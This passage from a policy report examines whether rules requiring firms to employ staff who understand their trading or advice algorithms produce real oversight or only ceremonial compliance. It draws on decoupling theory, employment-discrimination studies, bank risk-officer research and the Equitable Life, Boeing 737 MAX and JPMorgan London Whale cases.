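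We can't isolate the effect of RTS 6 by comparing the FCA's two reviews, because they covered different kinds of firms. The FCA made its 2018 observations before the rules took effect, and it looked at investment banks and investment managers as well as firms that trade with their own money. If compliance teams look stronger in 2025, that could be because the FCA reviewed only specialists that year.

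None of these studies compares the harm that algorithms do at firms under a comprehension duty with the harm at similar firms without one. Such a comparison would be difficult in Europe because RTS 6 took effect for all algorithmic trading firms on the same day. Serious accidents are also rare, so even a useful rule might prevent too few of them for anyone to notice.

A lack of market incidents is also weak evidence that staff understand the algorithms. In 2021, Culley's interviewees could not recall any incident caused by a failure of pre-launch checks, even though the pandemic had made markets extremely volatile. But Culley adds that no major incident had reportedly occurred outside Britain and the EU either, where firms did not have to follow RTS 6. In May 2022, a flash crash hit Nordic markets, more than four years after RTS 6 had taken effect there.

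ESMA (2024) and national regulators sent questionnaires to a sample of EU investment firms about their pre-trade controls. Most firms had such controls, but the way they implemented and governed them was "often divergent and not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). ESMA wrote its 2026 briefing partly to correct these problems. The questionnaires covered the controls and did not test what compliance staff knew.

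## Ceremonial compliance and the research on compliance officers

The small German trading firms that followed the numbering rule in name only were practising ceremonial compliance. Sociologists have studied this behaviour since the 1970s, mostly in schools, hospitals and American employment law. Their research suggests why a firm might hire someone who understands its algorithms and then carry on as before. It also includes some good evidence that making a particular person responsible can change what an organisation does.

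### Decoupling

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure, such as its posts, departments and written policies, from its daily work. They argued that organisations often adopt a structure because society considers it proper, and gain legitimacy and resources from it even if the work doesn't improve. But the structure may get in the way of the work. An organisation that needs both keeps the structure without making the work follow it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

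Meyer and Rowan argued that a decoupled organisation avoids looking closely at its own results. Hospitals, they wrote, try to ignore information on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. Managers leave the work to professionals and treat inspection as a formality, since a thorough inspection might expose the gap between the organisation's formal structure and its actual work.

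This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that such organisations depend on confidence and good faith, with people assuming that their colleagues are doing their jobs and politely overlooking signs that they are not. In a bank, the head of lending may believe that someone has checked the credit model, while the person who checked it believes that the head of lending reads the reports.

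Decoupling is most likely where outsiders find the output hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but they cannot easily show that a high-school graduate was poorly educated. An employee's understanding of an algorithm is more like the graduate's education than the car. Meyer and Rowan supported their theory with examples and did not measure how common decoupling is, so we cannot use it to estimate what share of firms would decouple in response to a comprehension duty.

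The theory suggests a test for a single firm. Its compliance is ceremonial if it would make the same decisions about its algorithms no matter what the person in the post found.

### How a post becomes proof

The sociologist Lauren Edelman applied these ideas to law, starting with a vague duty. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not clearly define it, so employers had to decide for themselves what compliance meant, according to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, which summarises an article she published in 1992. A duty to have someone with a "general understanding" of an algorithm leaves a firm with much the same freedom.

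The employer then creates something visible to outsiders. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) recounts, from earlier research, how American employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures after 1964 but often gave the officers no real authority to change discriminatory behaviour. Other employers copied these arrangements until they seemed normal, and lawyers told their clients that the arrangements offered protection in court.

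*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of compliance structures that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the employee had little power and when the case depended on something the judges could not observe.

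In a 2000 case, an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's complaints procedure told her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The judge acknowledged these defects but still ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

Krieger and colleagues used the same 1,024 opinions to measure how much this deference mattered. The employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower for each structure that a judge accepted without scrutiny, and about 70% lower for each structure that a judge examined and found adequate. An unexamined structure therefore helped the employer almost as much as one that the judge had found adequate. An employee with an average chance of at least partial victory, 43%, would drop to about 20% if the judge deferred to one structure.

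Some judges may have decided for the employer on other grounds and mentioned the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues admit that they cannot tell from written opinions whether this happened. But the pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more. It also held when employers asked to end a case without a trial, when judges must not draw inferences against the employee.

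Once the post or policy counts as proof, an employer gains little by changing its conduct. The same could happen with rules about algorithms, because a regulator cannot observe an employee's understanding, just as a judge cannot observe an employer's intent. But unlike a judge, who depends on the evidence the two sides bring, a regulator can visit the firm and ask the employee to explain the algorithm, provided the regulator can follow the answer.

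### Cosmetic compliance

The law can reward firms for ceremonial compliance. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec criticises American rules that reduce a firm's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. Under federal sentencing guidelines introduced in 1991, such a programme could cut a convicted firm's fine by up to 60%. Courts and regulators find it hard to tell whether a programme was effective, especially after something has gone wrong, but a firm can easily imitate the outward signs. A firm that profits from breaking the law can therefore buy a code of conduct and some training, and keep breaking the law at lower risk.

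Honest firms also have to spend money to match the industry's usual codes and training, or they face harsher penalties when an employee breaks the law, as will eventually happen in any large firm. Some insiders called the guidelines "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act of 1991". Krawiec points out that lawyers and consultants gain from this spending and help to shape what counts as compliance.

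Krawiec found only three large studies of whether the recommended programmes deter lawbreaking, and none showed that they do. In the latest, firms with more of the recommended elements had more wilful and repeated violations of workplace safety law. The researchers speculated that firms were using the programmes as cover, although firms already in trouble might also have more reason to adopt them.

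That study tested every recommended element of a compliance programme except appointing a specific person to take responsibility for it. A comprehension duty consists largely of such an appointment, so the evidence counts much more against codes and training than against appointing someone responsible.

### Failures that look like ceremony

A post can be ineffective without being ceremonial. The person in it may act in good faith but lack the skill, like the British compliance staff who could only rely on what the programmer told them. The firm may have appointed someone capable but not yet given that person enough time or help. A post that begins as a symbol may also gain influence later. In each case, an outsider would see a firm that employs an expert but has not changed its decisions.

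| Situation | Could the employee find a serious fault? | Would the firm act on a sound objection? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremonial compliance | Perhaps | No | A reason for the firm to listen |
| Honest incompetence | No | Yes | Training, or a different person |
| Under-resourced start | Only in the few algorithms examined so far | Yes | More time and staff |
| Symbol that gains force | Perhaps | Not at first | Work that other departments depend on |

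A regulator that mistakes one of these failures for another will choose the wrong remedy. Training does nothing for an expert whom everyone ignores, and a fine may not help a firm whose only reviewer is still working through a backlog. One failure can also turn into another over time. If a firm still has one person checking 200 algorithms after five years, it is probably choosing not to find out what a second reviewer would discover.

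A post that gains force over time is the hardest kind to recognise early. Edelman and Petterson (1999) found that equal-opportunity departments did not by themselves make workforces more diverse, but they did expand recruitment programmes aimed at women and minorities, which increased diversity. Anyone who judged the departments before those programmes had grown would have dismissed them as symbolic.

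### When making someone responsible works

The strongest evidence in favour of responsible staff also comes from employment. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, studied 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They combined the workplaces' annual federal reports on who held which jobs with a survey of when each had adopted various diversity programmes. They adjusted for changes that affected all workplaces in a given year. They also compared each workplace with itself over time, so the results would not be distorted if workplaces that had always been friendlier to women were more likely to hire diversity managers.

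The table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed. A dash means no statistically significant change.

| Change at the workplace | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Set up a diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Trained managers in diversity | – | −7% | – |
| Assessed managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |
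| Became a federal contractor | – | −4% | – |
| Had a federal compliance review | +8% | – | +8% |

Making someone responsible for diversity helped all three groups, while training managers helped none of them. Training did work better for white women in workplaces that had also appointed such a person. Kalev and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Max Weber's argument that an organisation pursuing a special goal needs specialists with the authority to pursue it. If a goal is everyone's job, managers with sales targets to meet will neglect it.

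The gains were small in absolute terms. In the average workplace that appointed diversity staff, black women's share of management jobs rose from 1.4% to an estimated 1.6%. The data combine all levels of management, so they do not show whether anyone reached top management.

The last two rows of the table matter most for a comprehension duty. An American firm that becomes a federal contractor must make a member of staff responsible for affirmative action, with "the authority, resources, support of and access to top management". That mandated post is better specified than anything in RG 255 or RTS 6. Becoming a contractor did not by itself increase diversity, but a review by federal officials, which 32% of the contractors went through, increased it for white women and black men.

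Full-time diversity staff also made less difference at contractors. They raised the odds for black women by 8% and for black men by 10%, compared with 23% and 27% at firms without federal contracts. For white women, the effect was larger at contractors, but the difference was not statistically significant. Contractors may have gained less because someone there was already responsible, or because some filled the post only to satisfy the government. The large effects come from firms that chose to create the post, so a regulator should expect less from firms it compels.

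Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found a similar pattern among American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Plants that had promised to police themselves were more likely to do so if regulators watched them closely and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor records were less likely to keep the promise. A staffing rule applies to reluctant firms as well as willing ones, so it probably depends even more on inspection.

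An Australian survey of 999 large businesses is less encouraging about compliance posts in general. In *The Framing Effects of Professionalism*, Rosen, Parker and Nielsen (2012) found that it made little difference to a firm's compliance whether the person in charge was a lawyer, a finance chief, a company secretary or a compliance specialist, though they had expected it to matter. Firms with a lawyer in charge perceived more legal risk and had more manuals and training. Firms with a specialist had fuller compliance structures, but the researchers judged these to be mostly formal and "likely largely symbolic".

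Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot show whether specialists built these structures or firms with many structures hired specialists. It does suggest that a regulator would gain little by specifying the profession of the person in the post, which weakens the case for rules that focus on credentials. But the survey did not cover the ability to understand a trading algorithm, and a law degree is a poor stand-in for that ability.

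### Winning a hearing inside the firm

Compliance officers know that colleagues may regard their posts as ceremonial. *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2017) describes interviews with 40 ethics and compliance officers by Niki den Nieuwenboer of the University of Kansas and colleagues. The officers reported serious challenges to the legitimacy of their role. Business leaders tended to assume that they "don't hire crooks" and so had little to worry about. It is also hard for officers to ask for a bigger budget, because when they do the job well, nothing happens.

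The officers responded with what the researchers called legitimacy work. Some avoided the word "ethics" and talked about integrity or business principles. Others reported figures, such as how many staff they had trained or how many people had called the ethics hotline. Den Nieuwenboer pointed out that these figures are ambiguous, because more calls could mean either that employees trust the hotline or that more of them are misbehaving.

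Someone employed to understand algorithms would face the same problem and could easily adopt the same solution. Reviewing 400 pieces of advice in a quarter sounds like an achievement, but the number doesn't show whether the advice was good. An officer may report such numbers to protect a useful post, but if managers and regulators then treat the numbers as the purpose of the post, the officer has helped make it ceremonial.

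Status can also help compliance officers get a hearing. *Compliance Elites*, by Baer, describes how American companies increasingly hire chief compliance officers with distinguished legal careers. In 2019 the cruise company Carnival, which had a record of environmental violations dating to at least the 1990s, appointed a former prosecutor as its first chief compliance officer, reporting directly to the chief executive. Colleagues are less likely to ignore someone with that background and direct access to the chief executive.

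Baer suspects that such people, having always done well under demanding targets, may not notice when a target is so severe that it encourages cheating, or when a department's results are too good to be true. Baer does not test this hypothesis. If it is right, it matters for algorithms, because astonishing returns from a trading model may come from an error in its data, and the person checking the model has to be suspicious of them.

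A high-profile appointment after a scandal can also be ceremonial. Gottschalk and Hamerton (2022), in *Roles of compliance officers*, argue that many companies respond to a scandal with new rules and reorganisations that amount to window dressing. They also use a corruption scandal in Libya involving the company Yara to show that compliance staff can face undue pressure during the wrongdoing.

### Two firms with one expert each

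These studies suggest that a mandated post is more likely to change a firm's conduct when four conditions are met. The person has enough time for the job, as the full-time diversity staff did. The job includes a specific result that someone can check, such as the share of women among managers. The person's work feeds into decisions the firm has to make anyway, as the work of equal-opportunity departments fed into recruitment. Someone outside the firm sometimes examines the results, as the federal reviewers did. The evidence is strongest for outside examination, because it comes from studies of both employment and pollution. No study tested all four conditions together.

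Alder and Birch are two invented robo-advice firms, subject to a rule that each must employ at least one person with a general understanding of its algorithm. Each firm takes on 1,000 new customers a month and recommends its growth portfolio to 20% of them. Each has appointed one expert, and the two experts have the same degree and ability. The firms' organisation charts and job descriptions are identical.

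Alder's expert reviews 30 pieces of advice a month, but also handles complaints and approves advertisements, and sees changes to the algorithm only after launch. Birch's expert works full time on the algorithm and must forecast in writing how each change will alter the recommendations before it is made. If the results differ from the forecast by more than five percentage points and nobody can explain why, Birch has to reverse the change. The regulator occasionally asks to see the forecasts.

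In January both firms reword a question about how customers would feel about losing money. The new wording confuses people close to retirement, and the share of customers who get the growth portfolio jumps to 35%.

Birch's expert had forecast that 22% of recommendations would be for growth, or 220 in all. At the end of January the expert finds 350 and traces the difference to the question's new wording. Birch restores the old wording and contacts the affected customers.

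Alder's expert notices the problem too. In the January sample, 11 of the 30 customers got the growth portfolio, when six would have been normal. The expert e-mails the head of product, who correctly replies that the software is working as designed. Nobody has to do anything further. In the monthly report to the board, the expert writes that 30 reviews found no departures from the algorithm's rules. By December, about 1,560 more customers have received the growth portfolio than Birch's expert would have forecast.

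Alder's compliance is ceremonial because no one there has to act on any of the e-mails. A single ignored e-mail, by itself, could be an accident. The firms' experts were equally competent, so a stricter examination would not have distinguished between the firms. A regulator that counted reviews would have preferred Alder because it completed 360 a year. Birch's arrangement could also become ceremonial if its expert learned to write forecasts too vague for any result to contradict.

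### From discrimination and pollution to algorithms

The theory of ceremonial compliance should apply quite well to algorithms, because it depends on features that comprehension duties share with civil rights law: a vague obligation, a visible way to meet it, and a result that outsiders struggle to observe. The evidence that responsible staff can succeed applies less well. Kalev and colleagues could count women and black people in management every year, as could the employers and their reviewers, and inspectors can measure chimney emissions. No such figure exists for how well a firm understands its algorithms, so a regulator would have to create a substitute, such as the accuracy of Birch's forecasts. A diversity manager also doesn't have to decipher anything comparable to a neural network.

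In some businesses, however, real oversight is in the firm's own interest. A trading firm whose algorithm malfunctions loses its own money, as Knight Capital did, and a bank with a bad model of default risk makes loans that customers don't repay. These firms have a reason to listen to a competent objection even if no regulator asks about it. Alder has much less reason, because its customers bear the losses and may not discover them for years. Ceremonial compliance is therefore a greater danger in financial advice than in trading.

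## Whether informed staff can object and be heeded

Even when a bank bears its own losses and so has good reason to listen, an employee who finds a fault in a model may be afraid to object, or the bank may ignore the objection. Independence, the third condition, is meant to make employees less afraid to object, and authority, the fourth, is meant to make their objections harder to ignore.

A reviewer's independence has at least four parts. The reviewer's pay should not depend on the model's launch, and the reviewer's boss should not be someone who wants it launched. Career prospects matter too, since few people will criticise a team they hope to join. Finally, the reviewer needs information that does not come only from the people who built the model. The British compliance staff who had to rely on what the programmer told them may have been willing to object, but they had no independent information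 on which to base an objection.

The strongest form of authority is a veto, which keeps a model out of use until the reviewer agrees. The power to stop a running model, such as access to a trading firm's kill function, works only after launch. Access to the board is weaker because it guarantees a hearing but not a particular result. When the cruise company Carnival hired its compliance chief, it added what Baer calls "dotted-line" reporting, an informal channel that lets the officer take information directly to the board.

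A person can have the independence to object to an algorithm without the power to be heeded, or the power without the independence. For example, an outside consultant with no stake in a model can write a damning report on it, but nobody has to read the report. The head of a trading desk can switch off any algorithm on the desk, but may earn a bonus from leaving it on.

### One man as chief executive and actuary

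Until 1988, Equitable Life, a British insurer owned by its policyholders, sold pensions that guaranteed a minimum rate for converting savings into a yearly income. When market rates fell below the guaranteed rates in the 1990s, it cut the final bonus of anyone who used the guarantee. The Equitable Life Inquiry's *Annuity Guarantees and the Hyman Case* reproduces an example that managers gave the directors in 1998. A customer has £100,000, of which £20,000 is final bonus, and a guaranteed rate of 10% when the market rate is 9%. If the customer uses the guarantee, Equitable cuts the bonus to £10,000 and pays 10% of £90,000, which is £9,000 a year, the same as the customer would have got without a guarantee. In July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled this practice unlawful. The ruling cost Equitable about £1.5 billion, and the company closed to new business that December.

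British law required every life insurer to have an appointed actuary, who investigated its finances each year. Supervisors relied heavily on the actuary's judgement. Roy Ranson had been Equitable Life's appointed actuary since 1982, and from 1991 to 1997 he was also its chief executive. He had as much authority as anyone in the company, but as actuary he could not be independent of the chief executive. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Equitable Life* (2008) concluded that the dual role had left supervisors unable to rely on the actuary as a "whistle-blower".

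The board also depended on Ranson. Penrose's *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry* (2004) found that he had not told the board about the risks that the policy on guarantees created for other customers. In a passage that a minister read to parliament (Hansard, 2004), Penrose described the non-executive directors, who had no other source of information, as "largely incapable of exercising any influence" on how Equitable managed its actuarial affairs.

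In November 1993 Andrew Soundy, an actuary on the staff, wrote to Ranson that customers might think the approach underhand, and proposed keeping the cost of the guarantees within the group of customers who had them. He then met Ranson and Chris Headdon, another senior actuary, but failed to persuade them. Soundy understood the problem almost seven years before the court's ruling, but he had no power over the policy. Ranson, whom he had to persuade, was both the chief executive and the official who should have warned the regulator.

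Supervisors had seen the danger and pressed Equitable to separate the two posts, but Equitable refused. The ombudsman criticised the supervisors for not considering their formal powers. In HM Treasury's *The Prudential Regulation of the Equitable Life Assurance Society* (2009), the government replied that the supervisors had no legal basis for insisting. It pointed out that parliament had barred a company's officers from being its auditors in 1989 but had never done the same for actuaries. Whichever side was right about the law, a regulator that relies on a particular employee should have an explicit power to stop that employee from holding a conflicting role.

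The dual role does not explain everything that went wrong. The ombudsman could not establish that it had harmed policyholders, and Penrose traced Equitable's weakness mainly to years of paying out more in bonuses than its assets could support. Separating the posts in 1997 did not produce an independent actuary. Headdon, who had spent years defending the policy and had opposed Soundy's proposal, had become actuary by August 1998, and in September he made it plain that actuarial staff should support the policy without question. He also wrote a side letter about a reinsurance contract. If the regulator had known about the letter, it would have placed a lower value on the contract. Penrose declined to comment on Headdon's intentions.

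In *Former Equitable chief hits out at Penrose conclusions*, Headdon called the inquiry's account unbalanced and blamed the court's ruling. Collins, Dewing and Russell argue in *Between Maxwell and Micawber* that Penrose's report is presented as factual but relies on characters and a plot, like any narrative. This is a reason to be cautious in judging Ranson's motives, but it hardly affects the facts that matter here, that one man held both posts and that a junior actuary objected in writing.

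### Boeing's engineers and the regulator's signature

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some manufacturers' employees do part of this work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees check whether designs meet the FAA's safety rules, while Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them. Their approval can stand in for the FAA's, and they know the aircraft well, often better than the FAA's own staff.

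In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, published in 2020 by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and had judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency.

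The committee also published results from a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, before the crashes. Of the employees acting for the FAA who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that pressure caused anyone to approve MCAS. Some of these engineers may have shared their colleagues' belief that pilots would react quickly, and people who work with the designers every day can adopt their assumptions without being pressured.

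The pressure continued after the crashes. In 2021 the FAA interviewed a small sample of these employees, and about a third described problems such as pressure or obstacles to speaking openly with the agency. The sample was too small to show whether matters had improved since 2016. But the share is striking, because two disasters and a congressional investigation had given Boeing strong reason to stop interfering with them.

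### A risk figure that fell by half

At JPMorgan Chase, the staff who checked models had independence and authority on paper. They belonged to the bank's risk division, and traders were supposed to get their approval before using a new model. In January 2012 these staff approved a faulty model that helped traders in London build up a huge position. The press called the buyer the "London Whale", and by the end of the year the bank had lost at least $6.2 billion. The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), which draws on e-mails, recorded calls and the report of the bank's own task force, though four key employees from the London office declined to be interviewed.

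The traders worked for the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. They dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank limited their risk partly by capping value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. In January the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row.

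Rather than cut its positions, the office sought approval for a new VaR model, which it expected to reduce the figure by 44%. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief risk officer raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, and expected the new model to be ready by then. Dimon later said that he could normally make such a decision in "seconds", relying on his risk managers. Patrick Hagan had developed the model. His supervisor, the head of the office's credit trading, told him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

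The validators found that Hagan had to enter data into several spreadsheets by hand, which they described as "error prone". They asked for plans, with dates, to fix the problems. They approved the model on 30 January although nobody had set any dates, and the office never completed the plans.

The validators let other problems pass without comment. The bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but this time they did not compare the two sets of results. They did little back-testing, because the office lacked the data for more. The installed model also included a component that they had never approved. According to the task force, a calculation error probably halved the model's measure of volatility. Even Hagan told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he was "very surprised" to learn how far the figure had fallen.

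| Date in 2012 | VaR under the old model | VaR under the new model | The office's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | $132 million | $66 million | $105 million (temporary) |
| 6 April | $192 million | $68 million | $95 million |

Someone recommended lowering the office's limit to $70 million to match the new model, but the bank left it at $95 million. By the end of March the traders had increased the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion without exceeding their VaR limit again. The bank withdrew the model on 10 May.

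SR 11-7, which calls for effective challenge, had been in force since April 2011, and JPMorgan's validators were competent enough to find some of the model's deficiencies. Yet in an e-mail three days before the approval, staff agreed that if the January tests looked all right, the bank should start using the model even before the validators had finished. The power to reject a model has little effect if colleagues plan to use it regardless of the decision. The task force found "some evidence" that the validators had hurried because of the pressure, and may have been more willing to overlook the operational flaws.

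According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the task force found that some risk managers did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge the office. The office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built their positions. JPMorgan Chase admitted in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that its scrutiny had not kept pace with the portfolio.

An official from the OCC, the bank's main supervisor, told the Senate investigators that without the hurried approval the traders would have had to reduce their risk. That is plausible but uncertain, because the bank often let the office exceed its limits. The office broke its risk limits and advisories more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and the bank mostly ignored these breaches or raised the limit. In February a different risk measure indicated a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a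 year, close to the eventual loss, and a risk manager in the office dismissed it as "garbage". If the validators had refused, the bank might well have raised the VaR limit again. But Dimon would have had to approve a much larger figure, and he might have considered it for more than a few seconds.

The case also weakens the hope that firms will listen because their own money is at stake. JPMorgan as a whole had every reason to want an accurate risk figure, but the traders, who were the ones in daily contact with the model's developer, wanted a low one.

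### Risk officers and bank risk

Case studies are drawn from failures, so they cannot show whether independent and influential staff usually make a firm safer. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied this question in more than 70 large American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of the strength of each bank's risk function, based on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The index also covered the experience and activity of the board's risk committee.

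Banks that scored higher on the index before the 2007–08 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on the worst trading days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. The index measures the risk officer's authority better than the officer's independence. High pay relative to the chief executive's suggests that colleagues take the risk officer seriously, but it does not show what that pay depends on.

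Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) found a less comforting result in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, which also studied large American banks over roughly the same years. Banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to make more use of new and complex derivatives. Pernell and colleagues offer two explanations. The new officers saw their job as increasing returns for a given level of risk, and regarded derivatives as a way to do it. Traders may also have become less careful once someone else was in charge of risk. A comprehension duty could affect developers as the appointments may have affected traders, because a developer may test an algorithm less thoroughly knowing that an expert will check it.

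Both findings can be true, because the studies measured different things. Pernell and colleagues looked at whether banks had created a post, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli looked mainly at how much standing the people in it had. A bank can appoint a risk officer who is too junior to refuse a senior trader, and the appointment may give it a false sense of security. Derivatives can also reduce risk when a bank uses them as insurance, so larger holdings need not mean larger losses.

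An earlier version of Ellul and Yerramilli's paper weakens this second point, however. It found that banks with strong risk functions traded fewer derivatives before the crisis, which doesn't fit well with the idea that risk officers promoted derivatives. The difference between having a post and giving it standing is therefore the better explanation, although neither study tested it directly.

Reverse causation is a problem for both studies. A cautious board may pay its risk officer well and also avoid risky loans, so the officer's standing may result from the bank's caution rather than cause it. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between banks. It does not remove the effect of a change in a bank's attitude to risk, such as when a new chief executive promotes the risk officer and also sells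 the riskiest assets. In the other study, a bank that already planned to expand in derivatives may have hired a risk officer to prepare for it, so the appointment would have preceded the expansion without causing it.

On balance, there is some evidence that giving experts authority helps, but very little that merely appointing them does. As with diversity staff, a regulator that requires every bank to appoint a risk officer should not expect the same results as those seen at banks that chose to give theirs high standing.

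### Close to the builders or far from them

Staff who work close to a model's developers learn more about the model but find it harder to object. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft but felt pressure from their employer. The compliance officers who sat in a German trading room learned about the algorithms there, but they probably also got to know the traders, which would make it awkward to stop their work.

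The share of serious faults that draw an objection is the chance that a reviewer learns of such a fault multiplied by the chance that the reviewer then objects.

| Where the reviewer works | Learns of the fault | Objects, if aware of it | Faults that draw an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the builders' team | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| In a separate team with regular contact | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| In a separate team that sees only documents | 30% | 90% | 27% |

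In this example, a reviewer at a middle distance does best, and the two extremes do equally poorly. Different figures could easily favour one extreme. With a simple decision tree, a distant reviewer can learn almost everything from the documents, so distance does little harm. Closeness is more valuable with an opaque model, because much of what people know about it comes from building and testing it.

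A firm can also ease the trade-off by giving the distant reviewer a right to the code, the data and every test result. The reviewer's chance of learning about a fault might then rise from 30% to 50%. If the reviewer remained as willing to object, they would object to 45% of faults, more than in any row of the table. JPMorgan's validators needed such a right. They worked in a separate division but relied on the traders' office for data, and when it could not supply enough, they approved the model anyway.

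British insurers moved their actuaries further from power after Equitable Life. The regulator transferred key decisions about with-profits funds, the kind Equitable had run, from the appointed actuary to the board. *The roles of actuaries in UK life offices* (2015), based on a survey, interviews and an analysis of senior posts, found that few actuaries in the statutory role were directors. Actuaries were also more "siloed" than in the past, and insurers outsourced more of the posts reserved for actuaries than in 1990. These arrangements make another Ranson less likely. But an actuary who is not on the board may learn of a new bonus policy only after the directors have decided on it, and an outside consultant may not learn of it until the next annual review.

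### Rotation, reporting lines and whistleblowers

Rotation gives a reviewer's work to someone new after a fixed period, so a reviewer who hides a problem knows that a successor may find it. Andrew Hertzberg, José María Liberti and Daniel Paravisini (2010) tested this in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, using data from a bank in Argentina that reassigned its loan officers every three years. As reassignment approached, the officers' reports on borrowers became more accurate and contained more bad news. Officers' careers suffered less when they reported a problem themselves than when a successor exposed it.

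This is good evidence that rotation encourages candour. But while a loan officer's successor can pick up a borrower's file fairly quickly, the successor to someone who has spent three years studying a neural network may need months to catch up. For complex models, a firm could instead keep the regular reviewer and bring in a second person every few years to repeat part of the work. Rotation might have helped at Equitable, where a few senior actuaries defended the same policy for years.

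A separate reporting line stops the head of a business from controlling the person who checks it. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, found that American banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. But well-run banks may have been more likely to choose this arrangement, and share returns measure only indirectly whether anyone heeded an objection. A separate reporting line is also not always enough, since JPMorgan's validators already reported separately from the traders. Baer cites research arguing that debates about reporting lines pay too little attention to whether information reaches compliance officers and how they use it.

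Congress tried to strengthen the independence of employees who work on the FAA's behalf at Boeing and other manufacturers in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act lets the FAA approve these employees and penalise supervisors who interfere with them. An expert panel created under the act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the employees' management, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But the panel found that Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that determine whom it sends home first when work is short.

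Legal protection for whistleblowers helps employees who have already failed to persuade their firm. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who came forward under their own names, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. Money seemed to matter more than protection. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

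These cases involved alleged fraud, where an outsider can usually see why the conduct would be wrong. An employee who believes a model is unsound may have witnessed no crime and have only a technical argument to offer, which the regulator must be able to follow. In January 2012, JPMorgan sent the OCC copies of its internal e-mails about the new VaR model, and the OCC asked no questions.

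## How a regulator can tell a working function from an empty one

Without understanding JPMorgan's new VaR model, an examiner could ask why a bank that had just broken its risk limit was adopting a model that would cut its VaR figure by 44%. A regulator that cannot assess a model has to assess the people who assess it. The fifth condition, verifiability, depends on whether it can. Even without the skill to validate the model itself, a regulator can compare the validator's conclusions with what later happened, or with what another bank concluded about the same borrower. It can also hide a fault in a model and see whether the validator finds it.

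### Evidence of structure and evidence of effect

Evidence of structure, such as posts, policies, reporting lines and minutes, shows that a firm has set up a function to check its models. Evidence of effect shows that the function changed something, for example that it led the firm to reject, alter or restrict a model, or that its staff found an error before a customer or a supervisor did.

A firm's structure is easy to imitate but still worth checking, because a bank without a validator has no one to validate its models. A regulator can therefore fail a firm for gaps in its structure, but should check more than structure before passing one.

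Firms can fake some evidence of effect too. A validation team that needs rejections for its annual report can reject models that nobody wanted. It is harder to invent the whole history of a case, including what the validator wrote, who read it, and what the firm then changed in the code or the limits. A regulator can also check who finds a firm's faults first, although this covers only faults that have been found. Suppose 40 serious faults came to light at a bank over three years. The function is probably working if the bank's own staff found 30 of them, and probably isn't if examiners and customers found that many.

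### The European Central Bank's review

The best test of bank validation is the European Central Bank's review of the models that large euro-area banks use to calculate their capital requirements. EU law lets a bank use its own models if supervisors approve them, and requires the bank to validate them independently. A bank's capital requirement depends on its risk-weighted assets, in which riskier loans and investments count for more, so a model that understates risk reduces the capital the bank must hold.

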